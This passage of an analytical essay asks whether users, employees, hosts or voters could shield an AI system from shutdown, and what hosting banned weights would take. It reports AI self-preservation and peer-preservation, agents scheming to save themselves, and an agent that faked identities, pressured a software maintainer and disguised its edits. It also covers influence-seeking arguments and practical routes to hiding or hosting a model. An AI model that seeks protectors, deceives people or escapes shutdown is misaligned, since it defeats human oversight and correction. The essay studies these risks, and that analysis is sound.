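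So a plea can work on some people within minutes, without a long friendship or useful service. But people lost nothing and broke no rule by leaving Nao on, and no one in either experiment told them that the robot was dangerous. The most similar case would be that of an owner who finds an unauthorized agent on her computer and is free to ignore it. The experiments are less like the case of an engineer who shuts down a model in a distant data centre on her employer's orders and never has to talk to it.

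### A safety problem or a fair complaint?

Some people think users' attachment to GPT-4o was a reason to withdraw it sooner. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model so sycophantic that it praised even plainly dangerous decisions. Families began suing the company in August, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. A member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

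On this view, the protest is a symptom of the harm, because when a model keeps its users by flattering them, the people it harms most may be the first to defend it. But the lawsuits are still only allegations, and the same warmth may have helped some users and harmed others. The campaign to bring back GPT-4o says that 75% of the users it surveyed had better relationships with other people while they had stable access to the model, though this figure also comes from an interested party.

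The protesters see themselves as badly treated customers. They had paid for a service, built work and habits around it, and got about two weeks' notice. Some had selected one model and received answers from another. Wu points out that a large firm can protect itself against such changes by contract, while an individual subscriber usually can't. The protesters' complaint would be just as fair if GPT-4o had been ordinary software rather than an AI.

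Consumer law can support either side. The campaign wanted regulators to treat the removal as deceiving consumers. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, alleging that the company harmed children and deceived adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*).

Both readings can be right, since people may deserve more notice before they lose something, even if it is bad for them. A developer can address the fair part of the complaint without keeping every model on sale. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. That promise would be harder to keep for a misaligned model, because a stored copy can be restarted. That model's fans might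 have a legitimate complaint about notice and refunds and still be wrong to want it back.

So far, people have defended AI systems mostly with posts, petitions and cancelled subscriptions. They once got a withdrawn model back, for six months. These campaigns resemble the marches for Coke in Kingston more than the quiet help that kept Messina Denaro free. Neither Lai nor Wu reports any theft of weights, hidden copies or sabotage. But GPT-4o's users had little opportunity for any of these, because OpenAI held the only known copies of the weights. They also had no reason to be secretive about a lawful product. Their petitions are little evidence of how they would have behaved with a copy on their own computers and an order to delete it.

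## Do AI systems seek human protectors?

A system can come to have protectors in three ways. It may plan to gain them, having worked out that people who depend on it will resist its shutdown. Its developer may train it to please users, some of whom then defend it. Or it may outlast other systems because people happened to defend it and not them. All three could lead to the same petition against shutdown, but only planning requires the system to have any aim concerning its own shutdown.

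### Useful now, dangerous later

The best-known account of how planning could arise is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving, which he calls policies, and keeps those that score well on some measure. If some of these policies understand the world well and aim to gain influence, they will score well too, because doing the job well is a good way to be given more to do. The score alone can't distinguish a system that aims to help people from one that helps them in order to gain influence.

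Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such influence-seekers. He worries because influence helps with a wide range of goals, while the developer's intended goal is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending. But if it still slightly misunderstands the goal at that point, a small step towards influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a small step towards understanding the goal.

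Influence-seekers would also be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training away systems that noticeably chase rewards may leave behind influence-seekers, which are harder to spot and dislodge.

In Christiano's account, influence-seeking AI systems at first look like good products, earning money for their owners, giving reasonable policy advice and trying to make people happy. They stop cooperating only once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. He expects that many people would sympathize with AI systems in such a conflict, but mentions this only in passing. He explains why a system might make itself useful to gain influence, but leaves open whether it would seek people's support to defend that influence.

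### What have tests and incidents shown?

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that leading models resisted the shutdown of other models without being told to. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found them about as protective of human colleagues facing dismissal as of other models. The protectors in those experiments were AI systems, but Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes tried to persuade the user not to go ahead with the shutdown, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. It did so on behalf of another model, and it appealed to fairness rather than offering the user anything.

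The researchers don't know why the models did this. Kahn also describes work at Google DeepMind on earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves. The scheming almost disappeared when the prompt no longer stressed the importance of achieving the goal, so some of those models may have been protecting their task more than themselves.

An incident in July 2026 involved real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

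In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, who approve changes to the project, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

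The agent was trying to complete the exercise, not to win protection. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI can't yet say when it understood that it was dealing with real people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it still worked out whose approval it needed and tried to get it.

It also faked its supporters. An agent can invent people immediately and with little effort, while earning a neighbourhood's gratitude might take months of service. But invented people can't lend a computer or vote, and in this case they failed to persuade even one careful maintainer.

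No documented case shows an AI system building a community of people to protect it from shutdown. One agent in AISI's exercise left public messages offering to collaborate, but it addressed them to other AI agents. Later agents reused the accounts it had left behind. The lack of cases doesn't rule out planning, because a capable planner might look just like a helpful product, as Christiano's argument implies. Ordinary helpfulness isn't a sign of planning either, since a system with no hidden aim would behave the same way.

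### Spiral personas

The nearest thing to such a community appeared on Reddit in 2025. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes users who came to act on behalf of a chatbot persona, the character they met in conversation. She calls these characters "spiral personas" because they kept talking about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Most cases began with GPT-4o, and their number rose sharply in April 2025.

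A typical user announced that their AI had "awakened" and began posting long texts that it had written. Many then took on a project, such as spreading "seeds", prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. When Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, they worked about half the time. Others made "spores", records of one persona that let a user recreate it later or on another company's model. Some wrote manifestos that they hoped would enter the training data of future models, and some campaigned for AI rights, often with very similar demands.

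A spore might preserve a familiar character after the developer retired the model, but it would not preserve the model itself. Saving one would be valuable to a misaligned AI only if the harmful aim belonged to the persona and could be passed on in a text file. If the aim were in the model's weights, the user would preserve little more than the way the system talks.

To find her cases, Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She used no AI assistance in case it sabotaged the work. In the comments she said she had recorded 115 specific cases, and she guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

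These 115 cases can't show how common spiral personas were, because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern and could find only people who posted in public. She would have missed users who met such a persona and closed the window without posting about it. To her, the strongest predictors seemed to be heavy cannabis use, psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether these were more common in her cases than among other people who post about AI on Reddit.

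Her judgment that most of the personas harmed their users has a similar weakness, because she relied on what people posted and didn't interview them systematically. She also found only a few transcripts of the conversations, so it is often impossible to know whether the persona or the user first suggested the manifesto. Without that information, one can't distinguish planning by the persona from the user's own enthusiasm.

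Lopez considers several explanations, including a deliberate attempt by the AI to gain power. She thinks it most likely that the behaviour emerged without a plan, through personas that were usually not malicious. She is less sure about the campaign that brought GPT-4o back. She first attributed it to luck, then began to doubt this, and she warns that future models will know the tactic works. But the campaigners gave many reasons of their own, and their protest can be explained without any plan by the model.

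### Were the users rescuing someone?

Nostalgebraist, a commenter on Lopez's essay, objected that she had studied the strange texts closely but said little about what the users believed. Users who thought a conscious being was in trouble may have seen their posts as humanitarian aid. That would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism, since a parasite's host doesn't usually volunteer. Nostalgebraist compared the essay to an account of Christians as carriers of an infectious text that never mentions what Christians believe.

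Lopez replied that the users' willingness made no difference, because a fungus that infects an ant is still a parasite even if the ant feels happy while spreading it. She also thought that many users were motivated by a sense of their own importance, which the AI had planted and reinforced. Other commenters doubted that the AI had planted it, since people who already had grand ideas about themselves might be most drawn to such a persona.

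The users' beliefs matter a great deal to whether an AI can buy protection with services. Someone who thinks he is rescuing a captive mind acts out of that belief, not to repay the AI for help with his rent. He probably won't accept another company's chatbot as a substitute, and he may take risks that a satisfied customer wouldn't. But his loyalty depends on the belief. According to Lopez, when users broke away, it was most often after the AI told them too blatant a lie. A person whose rent an AI pays might stay loyal despite the same lie.

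Lopez had noticed that many personas used the word "ache" for having no continuity from one chat to the next, and she thought this might point to a real experience. In *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous blogger also objected that the models had learned from largely the same texts and that users were copying one another's prompts, so similar wording is poor evidence that the personas arrived at it independently. A better test would ask models trained before the boom neutral questions about the gap between chats.

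The blogger also disputed Lopez's view that the persona is the agent and the model is little more than the material it runs on. Other models could keep a spiral persona going, but GPT-4o started the vast majority of them. Something about that model must have made these personas easy to produce. If so, the developer has a good deal of control, because it can retrain or withdraw the model without tracking down every persona.

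### What would selection predict?

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas asks what we should expect to see if spiral personas behave like parasites. He argues that the pattern of information passing between people and models is the thing that reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona might sincerely ask for peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm its users, so a persona's kindness, even if real, would be a poor guide to the danger.

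Parasites that need their host for a long time tend to harm it less. Douglas applies this to four ways in which the pattern could spread:

| How the pattern spreads | What it needs from the person | Harm to the person that selection would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | To stay well enough to keep coming back | Low |
| Posts and recruitment online | To function long enough to post | Higher |
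| Text that enters training data | Only to upload it | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit from selection |

Long relationships would probably produce the most useful protectors. A user who is doing well has nothing to complain about, and their family has no reason to contact the developer or a regulator. Medellín's gangs may benefit from orderly streets in a similar way.

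Douglas expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, each suited to its own way of spreading. He expected features that help the pattern spread, such as calls for AI rights and a desire for continuity, to persist, and the spirals and alchemical symbols to be more likely to drift. He also predicted that if developers suppressed the personas, versions that evaded the suppression would appear within months. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, he wrote, that would be evidence against strong selection. No follow-up survey seems to exist. One commenter on Douglas's essay observed that new cases had largely ended with GPT-4o, which counts against the claim that the pattern can move freely between models.

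The same commenter thought ordinary training was a better explanation, and one that didn't require any text to evolve. A model rewarded for engagement or approval would learn to produce vaguely spiritual talk for people who respond to it, much as a guru learns when to use such talk.

Another commenter argued that this was not Darwinian evolution, because computers copy weights without errors and developers change them by training. This is true of the weights, but people can edit a seed before they repost it, and some versions will spread further than others. Douglas notes that the pattern has had little time to adapt if each round of copying takes days or weeks and few people are involved.

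Well-loved systems can also come to make up a larger share of models without being copied or planning it, because developers retire them less often. Suppose that developers run 20 models, ten of which have devoted users. Each year they retire half of the models without devoted users but only a fifth of those with them. After three years, about five models with devoted users and one without remain, so the share with devoted users has risen from 50% to roughly 80%. These figures are invented, and GPT-4o's extra six months suggest that the real advantage may be small. But the traits people defend can outlast the model. OpenAI, for example, said it had given GPT-4o's successors more personality.

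### Does it matter what the system intends?

Training for approval is the explanation with the most evidence. OpenAI said in May 2025 that GPT-4o's sycophantic update had included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update lasted only days, so it can't account for all the attachment to the model. But spiral personas were concentrated in GPT-4o and declined once that model was gone, which also fits a model that had learned to please. Christiano warned in 2019 that it is easier to train a system to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

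The evidence for survival is GPT-4o's reprieve and some prompts that users shared. The evidence for planning is a coherent argument and a few signs that models have some of the skills a planner would need.

An AI system's intention makes little difference to the resistance officials first meet when they try to shut it down. An official who receives 20,000 letters has the same problem whether the model tried to elicit them or merely flattered the people who wrote them. A user who refuses to delete his copy keeps the model running either way.

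Intention matters more once the developer or the authorities respond. A system that pleases people out of habit has no strategy to revise, so its developer can find out what users are attached to, offer it in a safer model and give them time to move. A planning system could adapt. If lonely users' letters failed to protect it, it might turn instead to one engineer with access to spare servers. It might also behave well whenever it suspected a test, so that training against its visible attempts could teach it to hide them. Selection can produce evasion too, but more slowly, because each new variant has to succeed with real people before it spreads.

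A developer could look for signs that an AI system is deliberately seeking human protectors by offering its users an equally good replacement and watching how the old system behaves. If the system pleases people only out of habit, it should help them switch as readily as it helps with other tasks. A system that wants protectors would have a reason to make the replacement look worse, although a careful one might still recommend the replacement if it knew the developer was watching.

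## Could users or employees hide or host an AI ordered shut down?

Protectors can keep a large model running only if they have a copy of its weights, enough specialized hardware, steady electricity and a network connection through which people can reach it. This is true whether the system set out to win protectors or gained them by pleasing people. An ordinary family can supply the bed, food and silence that a fugitive mafia boss needs. Neighbours could keep quiet about a model just as easily, but hardly any of them own the hardware to run a large one.

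### How big a machine does a large model need?

The French company Mistral put the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports. The model has about 1,050 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. At one byte per parameter, it takes up:

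1,050 billion × 1 byte = 1,050 billion bytes, or 1,050 gigabytes (GB)

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold nearly all of this in the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. The model uses only about 52 billion parameters in each step, but the set changes from step to step, so the rest have to stay in memory too.

An Nvidia H200 accelerator has 141 GB of memory, so eight have 1,128 GB. The model just fits, leaving 78 GB for the conversations it is processing. Supermicro and other manufacturers sell servers with eight H200s. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that every example in Mistral's instructions also uses eight accelerators.

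IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts the price of such a server at $320,000 to $420,000. One reseller's listing, *NVIDIA DGX H200 8x 141GB + 5y full Std support*, gives a price of about $543,000 with five years of support. That machine weighs 170 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. If it ran at full power all year, it would use about 89,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as eight American homes use.

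Storing each parameter less precisely makes the model smaller. The table takes the sizes of the compressed versions from Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*.

| Version | Size | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (one byte) per parameter | About 1,050 GB | Server with eight 141 GB accelerators |
| Mistral's 4-bit version | About 610 GB | Four newer data-centre accelerators |
| Other developers' 2-bit versions | 302 to 378 GB | Desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |
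| Other developers' 1-bit version | 233 GB | The same desktop |

Nobody has published measurements of how much worse the 1-bit and 2-bit versions are. A user who kept one might find that it no longer gave the advice or company she wanted. Storing a model is much easier than running it, since even the full file would fit on an ordinary external drive. But a copy that isn't running can't help anyone, so it earns no further goodwill.

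A group of users could share the cost of a server that one user could not afford. Suppose a server costs $420,000 and lasts four years, and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The server would cost about $105,000 a year, plus about $15,000 for power. If it could serve 500 households, each would pay $20 a month, the price of many chatbot subscriptions. This would be an ordinary cooperative if it ran an open model that nobody had banned, but after a shutdown order, any one of the 500 households paying for the server could report it.

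Most AI hardware belongs to a few very large companies. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data don't cover every owner, but the remaining 29% would still include many thousands of servers. Some belong to smaller companies that rent them out. Renting avoids the purchase price, but the owner can switch the machine off when a shutdown order arrives.

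Restricting sales doesn't keep such machines away from every buyer, though it can make hosting an AI more expensive. Reuters reports that servers with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States and around a million dollars in China, where Nvidia isn't allowed to sell them.

### Closed models leave users nothing to hide

Users of closed models such as GPT-4o and Fable 5 have no copy to hide or host. At most they have a record of their conversations, which might let them recreate a persona on another model, as some Soulmate users tried to do.

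This limits what a misaligned AI could gain by serving millions of people through its developer's app, since those users could not host it even if they worked together.

### Open weights can't be recalled, but most hosts can be found

A shutdown order to Mistral would stop the company's own service and make new copies of Large 4 harder to obtain, but it would not affect copies people already have. Mistral advertises that customers can run the model on their own servers.

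But most people can't run a model of this size themselves, even if they can download it, so they have to go through a company that runs it. Those companies are fairly easy to identify, because Mistral's licence lets people use and modify the model but requires anyone who sells access to it as a service to have a separate agreement with Mistral. According to Lautier, Microsoft was the first large cloud company to offer it. An authority could ask Mistral for the names of its licensees and order them to stop offering the model.

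After that, the model would survive mainly among organizations with their own servers and people willing to use a compressed copy. A hospital that ran the model for its own staff might need a replacement before it could comply, but it would have managers and lawyers to handle the order. A hobbyist could ignore the order more easily, but doing so would help far fewer people.

How much these hosts could offer depends on how good open models are. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by four months on average. The lag in cyber security is longer, at six to seven months, according to an October analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading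 models within a year. The true lags may be longer if developers of open models focus on doing well in public tests.

If a government shuts down a closed model because of what it can do, these estimates suggest that people could download a model about as capable less than a year later. The new model would not necessarily share the old one's harmful aim, because similar test scores don't show that two models have similar aims.

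The short lag also gives users less reason to take risks for a banned model. Within a few months, someone who depended on one for help with benefit claims could probably find an open model that worked as well. She would stay loyal to the banned model for longer if she valued its character, or if it kept records of her case that the replacement didn't have.

### An agent needs the people who run the machines

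When an agent runs without authorization, the people who own and administer its computers matter more than the people it serves. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed other companies' systems, but the models directing them ran on machines OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company stopped the agents.

| July 2026 | What happened |
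|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and stops the tests |
| 23 | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped, and have locked its weights |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
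| 29 | By this date, staff have found one more running version from the same family and shut it down |

OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of the alert. It could act that quickly because its staff controlled the machines and didn't have to persuade an outside owner or apply for a warrant. Noticing the problem took much longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

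Even so, OpenAI needed nine more days to find the last version, which was on its own network and which no human was trying to hide. An authority looking for copies on thousands of strangers' machines would have no list of where to look. It would depend on the owners to search and to want to find the copies.

Most owners would probably remove an AI that was running on their computers without permission, because it would use their electricity, slow their other work and put their customers' data at risk. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them as part of its own response. The AI agents involved had given the company no reason to protect them.

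An owner might be more willing to host an agent that earned money. On the figures above, a server costs about $330 a day to own and power, so hosting a large model would be a sacrifice unless the agent earned the owner at least that much. An agent could also run on a smaller model, which many more people could host, though it would usually be less capable. In either case, the agent would depend more on being useful to one owner than on being liked by a neighbourhood.

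### Which employees could help?

Some staff at AI developers can access the weights, and some staff at data centres can access the machines. Users of a closed model cannot copy it, however many of them there are, but an employee who smuggled out a copy would make it possible for other people to host it.

Developers can reduce this risk by limiting who has access to a model's weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved the affected models into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A sympathetic engineer who could have copied the weights on 19 July might have had no access a week later. Anyone trying to protect a model this way would therefore have to act before the developer became suspicious.

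An employee would have a harder time keeping a model running in secret on the servers the company uses. A popular model takes up many chips that other teams want, so several colleagues would have to overlook it. The servers also often belong to another company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the five largest owners of computing power. In that case either company can cut the model off, so staff at the developer would also need staff at the data centre to help, or at least not notice.

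Most people an AI pays don't have this kind of access. The workers at Andon Market can open the shop and arrange the shelves, but the model behind their manager runs elsewhere. Someone paid $100 to hold a sign for an agent knows even less about where it runs. People like these could write letters or decline to tell an investigator who sent the money.

An AI could turn an outsider into a host, much like the human allies in Karnofsky's scenario, by paying for a server and for the person to look after it. This would cost less than the $600,000 a year needed to support 500 households. The host would give the AI a machine to run on, which the households could not, but he could also betray the whole arrangement by himself.

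### Could employees force a developer to reverse a shutdown?

Employees can also act openly and together, as OpenAI's staff successfully did in 2023. On 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had taken part in the dismissal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

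The staff were defending an executive, not a model, and their position was unusually strong. Nearly all of them agreed, and Microsoft had said it would hire them, so their threat to leave was believable. Many also stood to make money from a planned employee share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. They acted legally and openly. If the board had overruled them, the company would have been left with hardly any staff.

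Employees could make the same threat to save a model, most plausibly one whose revenue paid their salaries. But they may be less united over a model than they were over Altman. Before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one member of its technical staff said he hoped it would die soon, and the retirement set off no comparable staff revolt. If the company announced evidence that a model was misaligned, some of the people best able to understand that evidence would be its own employees, and they might be the first to want the model shut down.

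A threat to resign also works only against someone who can give in to it. OpenAI's board could reinstate Altman, but a developer can't cancel an order from a court or a government. The developer's employees could press it to appeal, or they could warn officials that the company would collapse. If they resigned, fewer people would be left to keep the model running.

### What would helpers risk in law?

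The US law against hiding fugitives, which carries up to five years in prison if the warrant is for a felony, applies only to hiding a person. Prosecutors would have to charge someone who hid an AI system under laws about property, evidence and court orders. No court seems to have applied those laws yet to someone who hid an AI system from a shutdown, so the rest of this section is an interpretation of general law.

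An employee who copied a developer's closed weights would most obviously risk being charged with trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in federal prison. Sending the weights abroad might also violate export controls.

A helper who hid a drive containing the weights to obstruct a federal investigation could face up to 20 years in prison under a law against hiding records or tangible objects. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that fish were not "tangible objects" under that law because the term covers only things that record or preserve information. A drive containing the weights would seem to meet that definition.

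Keeping quiet about a running copy is legally much safer than hiding or hosting it. American law doesn't generally require bystanders to report a crime, and the federal offence of concealing a felony requires some active step. A user who knew where a copy was running and told nobody would probably commit no offence, but lying to a federal agent about it would be a crime.

The law is least certain for people who run open weights at home. A federal court's injunction binds the company it names, the company's employees and agents, and others who know of the order and act in concert with them. It would not seem to bind someone who downloaded the model months earlier and has no dealings with the developer. The authorities would need a new order against that person, or a law against possessing or running the model.

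English law makes similar distinctions. Someone who knowingly helps a company break a court order can be in contempt of court, which carries a maximum sentence of two years. Hiding evidence from a criminal investigation can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, though actual sentences are usually far shorter. The offence of assisting an offender again requires a human offender.

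Legislators could close the gap by making it a crime to keep a banned model, but a harsh penalty could discourage people from reporting offenders, as Akerlof and Yellen argued about gangs. A neighbour who would report a company for running a dangerous system might not report a lonely man with a copy on his desktop if she expected him to get ten years in prison.

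## Could voters, companies or governments block a shutdown?

Anyone who hides a banned model or runs a copy in defiance of an order risks prosecution. Voters, companies and governments have safer options, because they can try to prevent the order or get it withdrawn. They can sue or vote against the official who signed it, and foreign governments can decline to help carry it out. Their success depends more on who wants to keep the system, and how much each of them would lose, than on how many of them there are.

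### Why a few losers can outweigh many winners

The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. His summary for a dictionary of economics, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organization lobbying for the tariff, and his dues alone almost certainly won't decide whether it passes. Each member's share of the benefit from his own effort also shrinks as the group grows, from a tenth in a group of ten identical members to a millionth in a group of a million.

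Suppose that shutting down a model is worth $2 to each of 200 million people, because it slightly lowers the risk of a disaster, and costs one company $100 million. The public gains $400 million, four times what the company loses. If a lobbying campaign raises the chance of a reprieve by one percentage point, it is worth $1 million to the company, which can sensibly spend half of that on lawyers. The same percentage point matters two cents to each member of the public. (All these figures are invented.)

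Devoted users are in a weaker position than the company. If 20,000 of them would each lose $2,000, each has a thousand times as much at stake as an ordinary citizen. But if one letter raises the chance of success by one in 100,000, it is also worth only two cents to its writer. People still write, out of anger or affection, and signing a petition takes only a minute. Even so, OpenAI's figures implied dozens of daily GPT-4o users for every signature on the petition to keep it, roughly as Olson would have expected.

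Large groups can overcome this problem with what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has helped. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organizations deduct dues from the rebates that farmers get from affiliated cooperatives. An AI that dealt with every user separately could do something similar, for instance by giving more of its time to people who had written to their representative. There seems to be no recorded case of this, and it would leave evidence in the chat logs.

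Olson also observed that poor and unemployed people have less access to selective incentives than established groups do. The neglected households that an AI might serve could therefore have the most to lose but be the least able to organize. A few large firms would find it easier to organize, because the firm with the most at stake might lobby even if nobody else did. The households would then benefit from its lobbying without contributing.

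Users are therefore much better placed to fight a shutdown if the developer is on their side. Anthropic contested the order against Fable 5, and its customers had the model back in under three weeks. GPT-4o's users opposed the developer itself, and their campaign's appeals to state and federal officials failed.

### How the Sicilian mafia moved votes

Criminal groups can offer politicians votes, which are more valuable than letters. The Christian Democrats dominated Italian governments after the war, and *Mafia in the ballot box* (De Feo and De Luca, 2017) measured how much the Sicilian mafia helped them in 12 elections to the lower house between 1946 and 1992. A 1987 police report named 80 of Sicily's 370 municipalities as mafia strongholds, and the paper compared the party's results there with its results in the rest of the island.

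A simple comparison could mislead, since mafia towns may have differed from other towns in many ways. The researchers therefore looked at what happened when the Communists gained on the Christian Democrats in the rest of Italy. In their model, parties bid for the mafia's help, and the incumbent has to pay more as the race tightens. The number of votes the mafia moves is

votes moved = e × (2/3 − 4A/9)

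where *A* is the incumbent's advantage with voters nationwide and *e* is larger when votes are cheaper to move. If *A* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the bracket rises from 0.53 to 0.62, so the mafia moves about a sixth more votes.

The results fit this prediction. Outside Sicily, the gap between the two parties narrowed by about 17 percentage points between 1958 and 1983. By the simpler estimate, that narrowing gave the Christian Democrats 3.5 extra points in mafia towns. The researchers trust a second estimate more, of about 13 points, which uses a map of the mafia from 1900 in case postwar politics had influenced where the mafia grew. In the province of Palermo, 13 points would be 60,000 to 102,000 votes. A former mafioso, Antonino Calderone, had independently put the figure at 75,000 to 100,000.

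The mafia seems to have received building work in return. As the national race tightened, the share of workers employed in construction rose 4.5 percentage points more in mafia towns than elsewhere, on the researchers' preferred estimate. This evidence is weaker, because the difference disappeared when they compared each mafia town with a neighbour. The researchers think some of the extra work spilled over into neighbouring towns.

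Delivering votes did not protect the mafia from the courts indefinitely. In the Maxi Trial, which ended in December 1987, judges in Palermo convicted more than 300 mafiosi. Earlier that year, the mafia had moved its votes away from the Christian Democrats because the party's leaders had failed to intervene.

De Feo and De Luca stress that violence sets the mafia apart from churches and unions. A mafia can frighten people into voting against their own preference, while a church can ask its believers to support a party but has little influence over anyone else. An AI that relied on services would be like the church, able to count only on people who wanted to keep it. Those people would matter most if they were concentrated in a place with a close election. Even if everyone who signed the GPT-4o petition had been an American voter, they would have averaged only about 55 per seat in the House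 of Representatives.

### What does the public want?

Most Americans want more control over AI, including most frequent users. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Among frequent users, 62% wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% agreed with that view in a separate poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

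Even so, people might not support every shutdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,051 adults, people wanted companies to slow down but very few wanted AI stopped completely. Many thought the country needed AI to compete with China. None of these polls asked about switching off a particular system that people already used.

The majority also doesn't hold its opinion very strongly. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI, compared with 61% who included inflation and the cost of living. The figure for AI has risen quickly, from 7% in December 2025. But a politician who gave in to a small group over one model might still lose few votes, since most people who disagreed would be voting on other issues, though a serious incident could change that within days.

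People might also want to protect AI systems because they believe the systems can feel. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, has asked Americans about this since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in the institute's late 2024 survey of 1,099 adults, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it did not and 38% weren't sure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 about one in five thought that some AI was sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

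Concern about sentience seems to make people cautious about building sentient AI. In the 2024 survey, 66% supported a ban on developing it. It is unclear whether support rose or fell from 2023, because Pauketat and colleagues report 62% for that year while an earlier Sentience Institute press release reports 69%. People who support a ban could still object to deleting a sentient system that already exists, but the survey data reported here don't measure how many people hold both views.

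People who use AI for comfort are also divided over whether it should have legal rights. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) covers 353 people who had used an AI tool for emotional support. Of these, 38% favoured limited rights for some very advanced AIs, 8% wanted rights similar to those of humans, and 34% opposed any legal rights. The sample is small, with a margin of error of almost seven points, but the results give little reason to think that these users would vote as a bloc.

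Several states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its courts and other public bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry.

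These laws prevent an AI from owning the server it runs on or asking a court in its own name to stop a shutdown, but they restrain its protectors much less. A developer that would lose revenue can still sue, and so can a customer with a contract. A company that works on an AI's behalf can own property like any other company.

### Could an AI talk people out of it?

An AI might also change the minds of people it hasn't helped. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how persuasive current models are, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they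 were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

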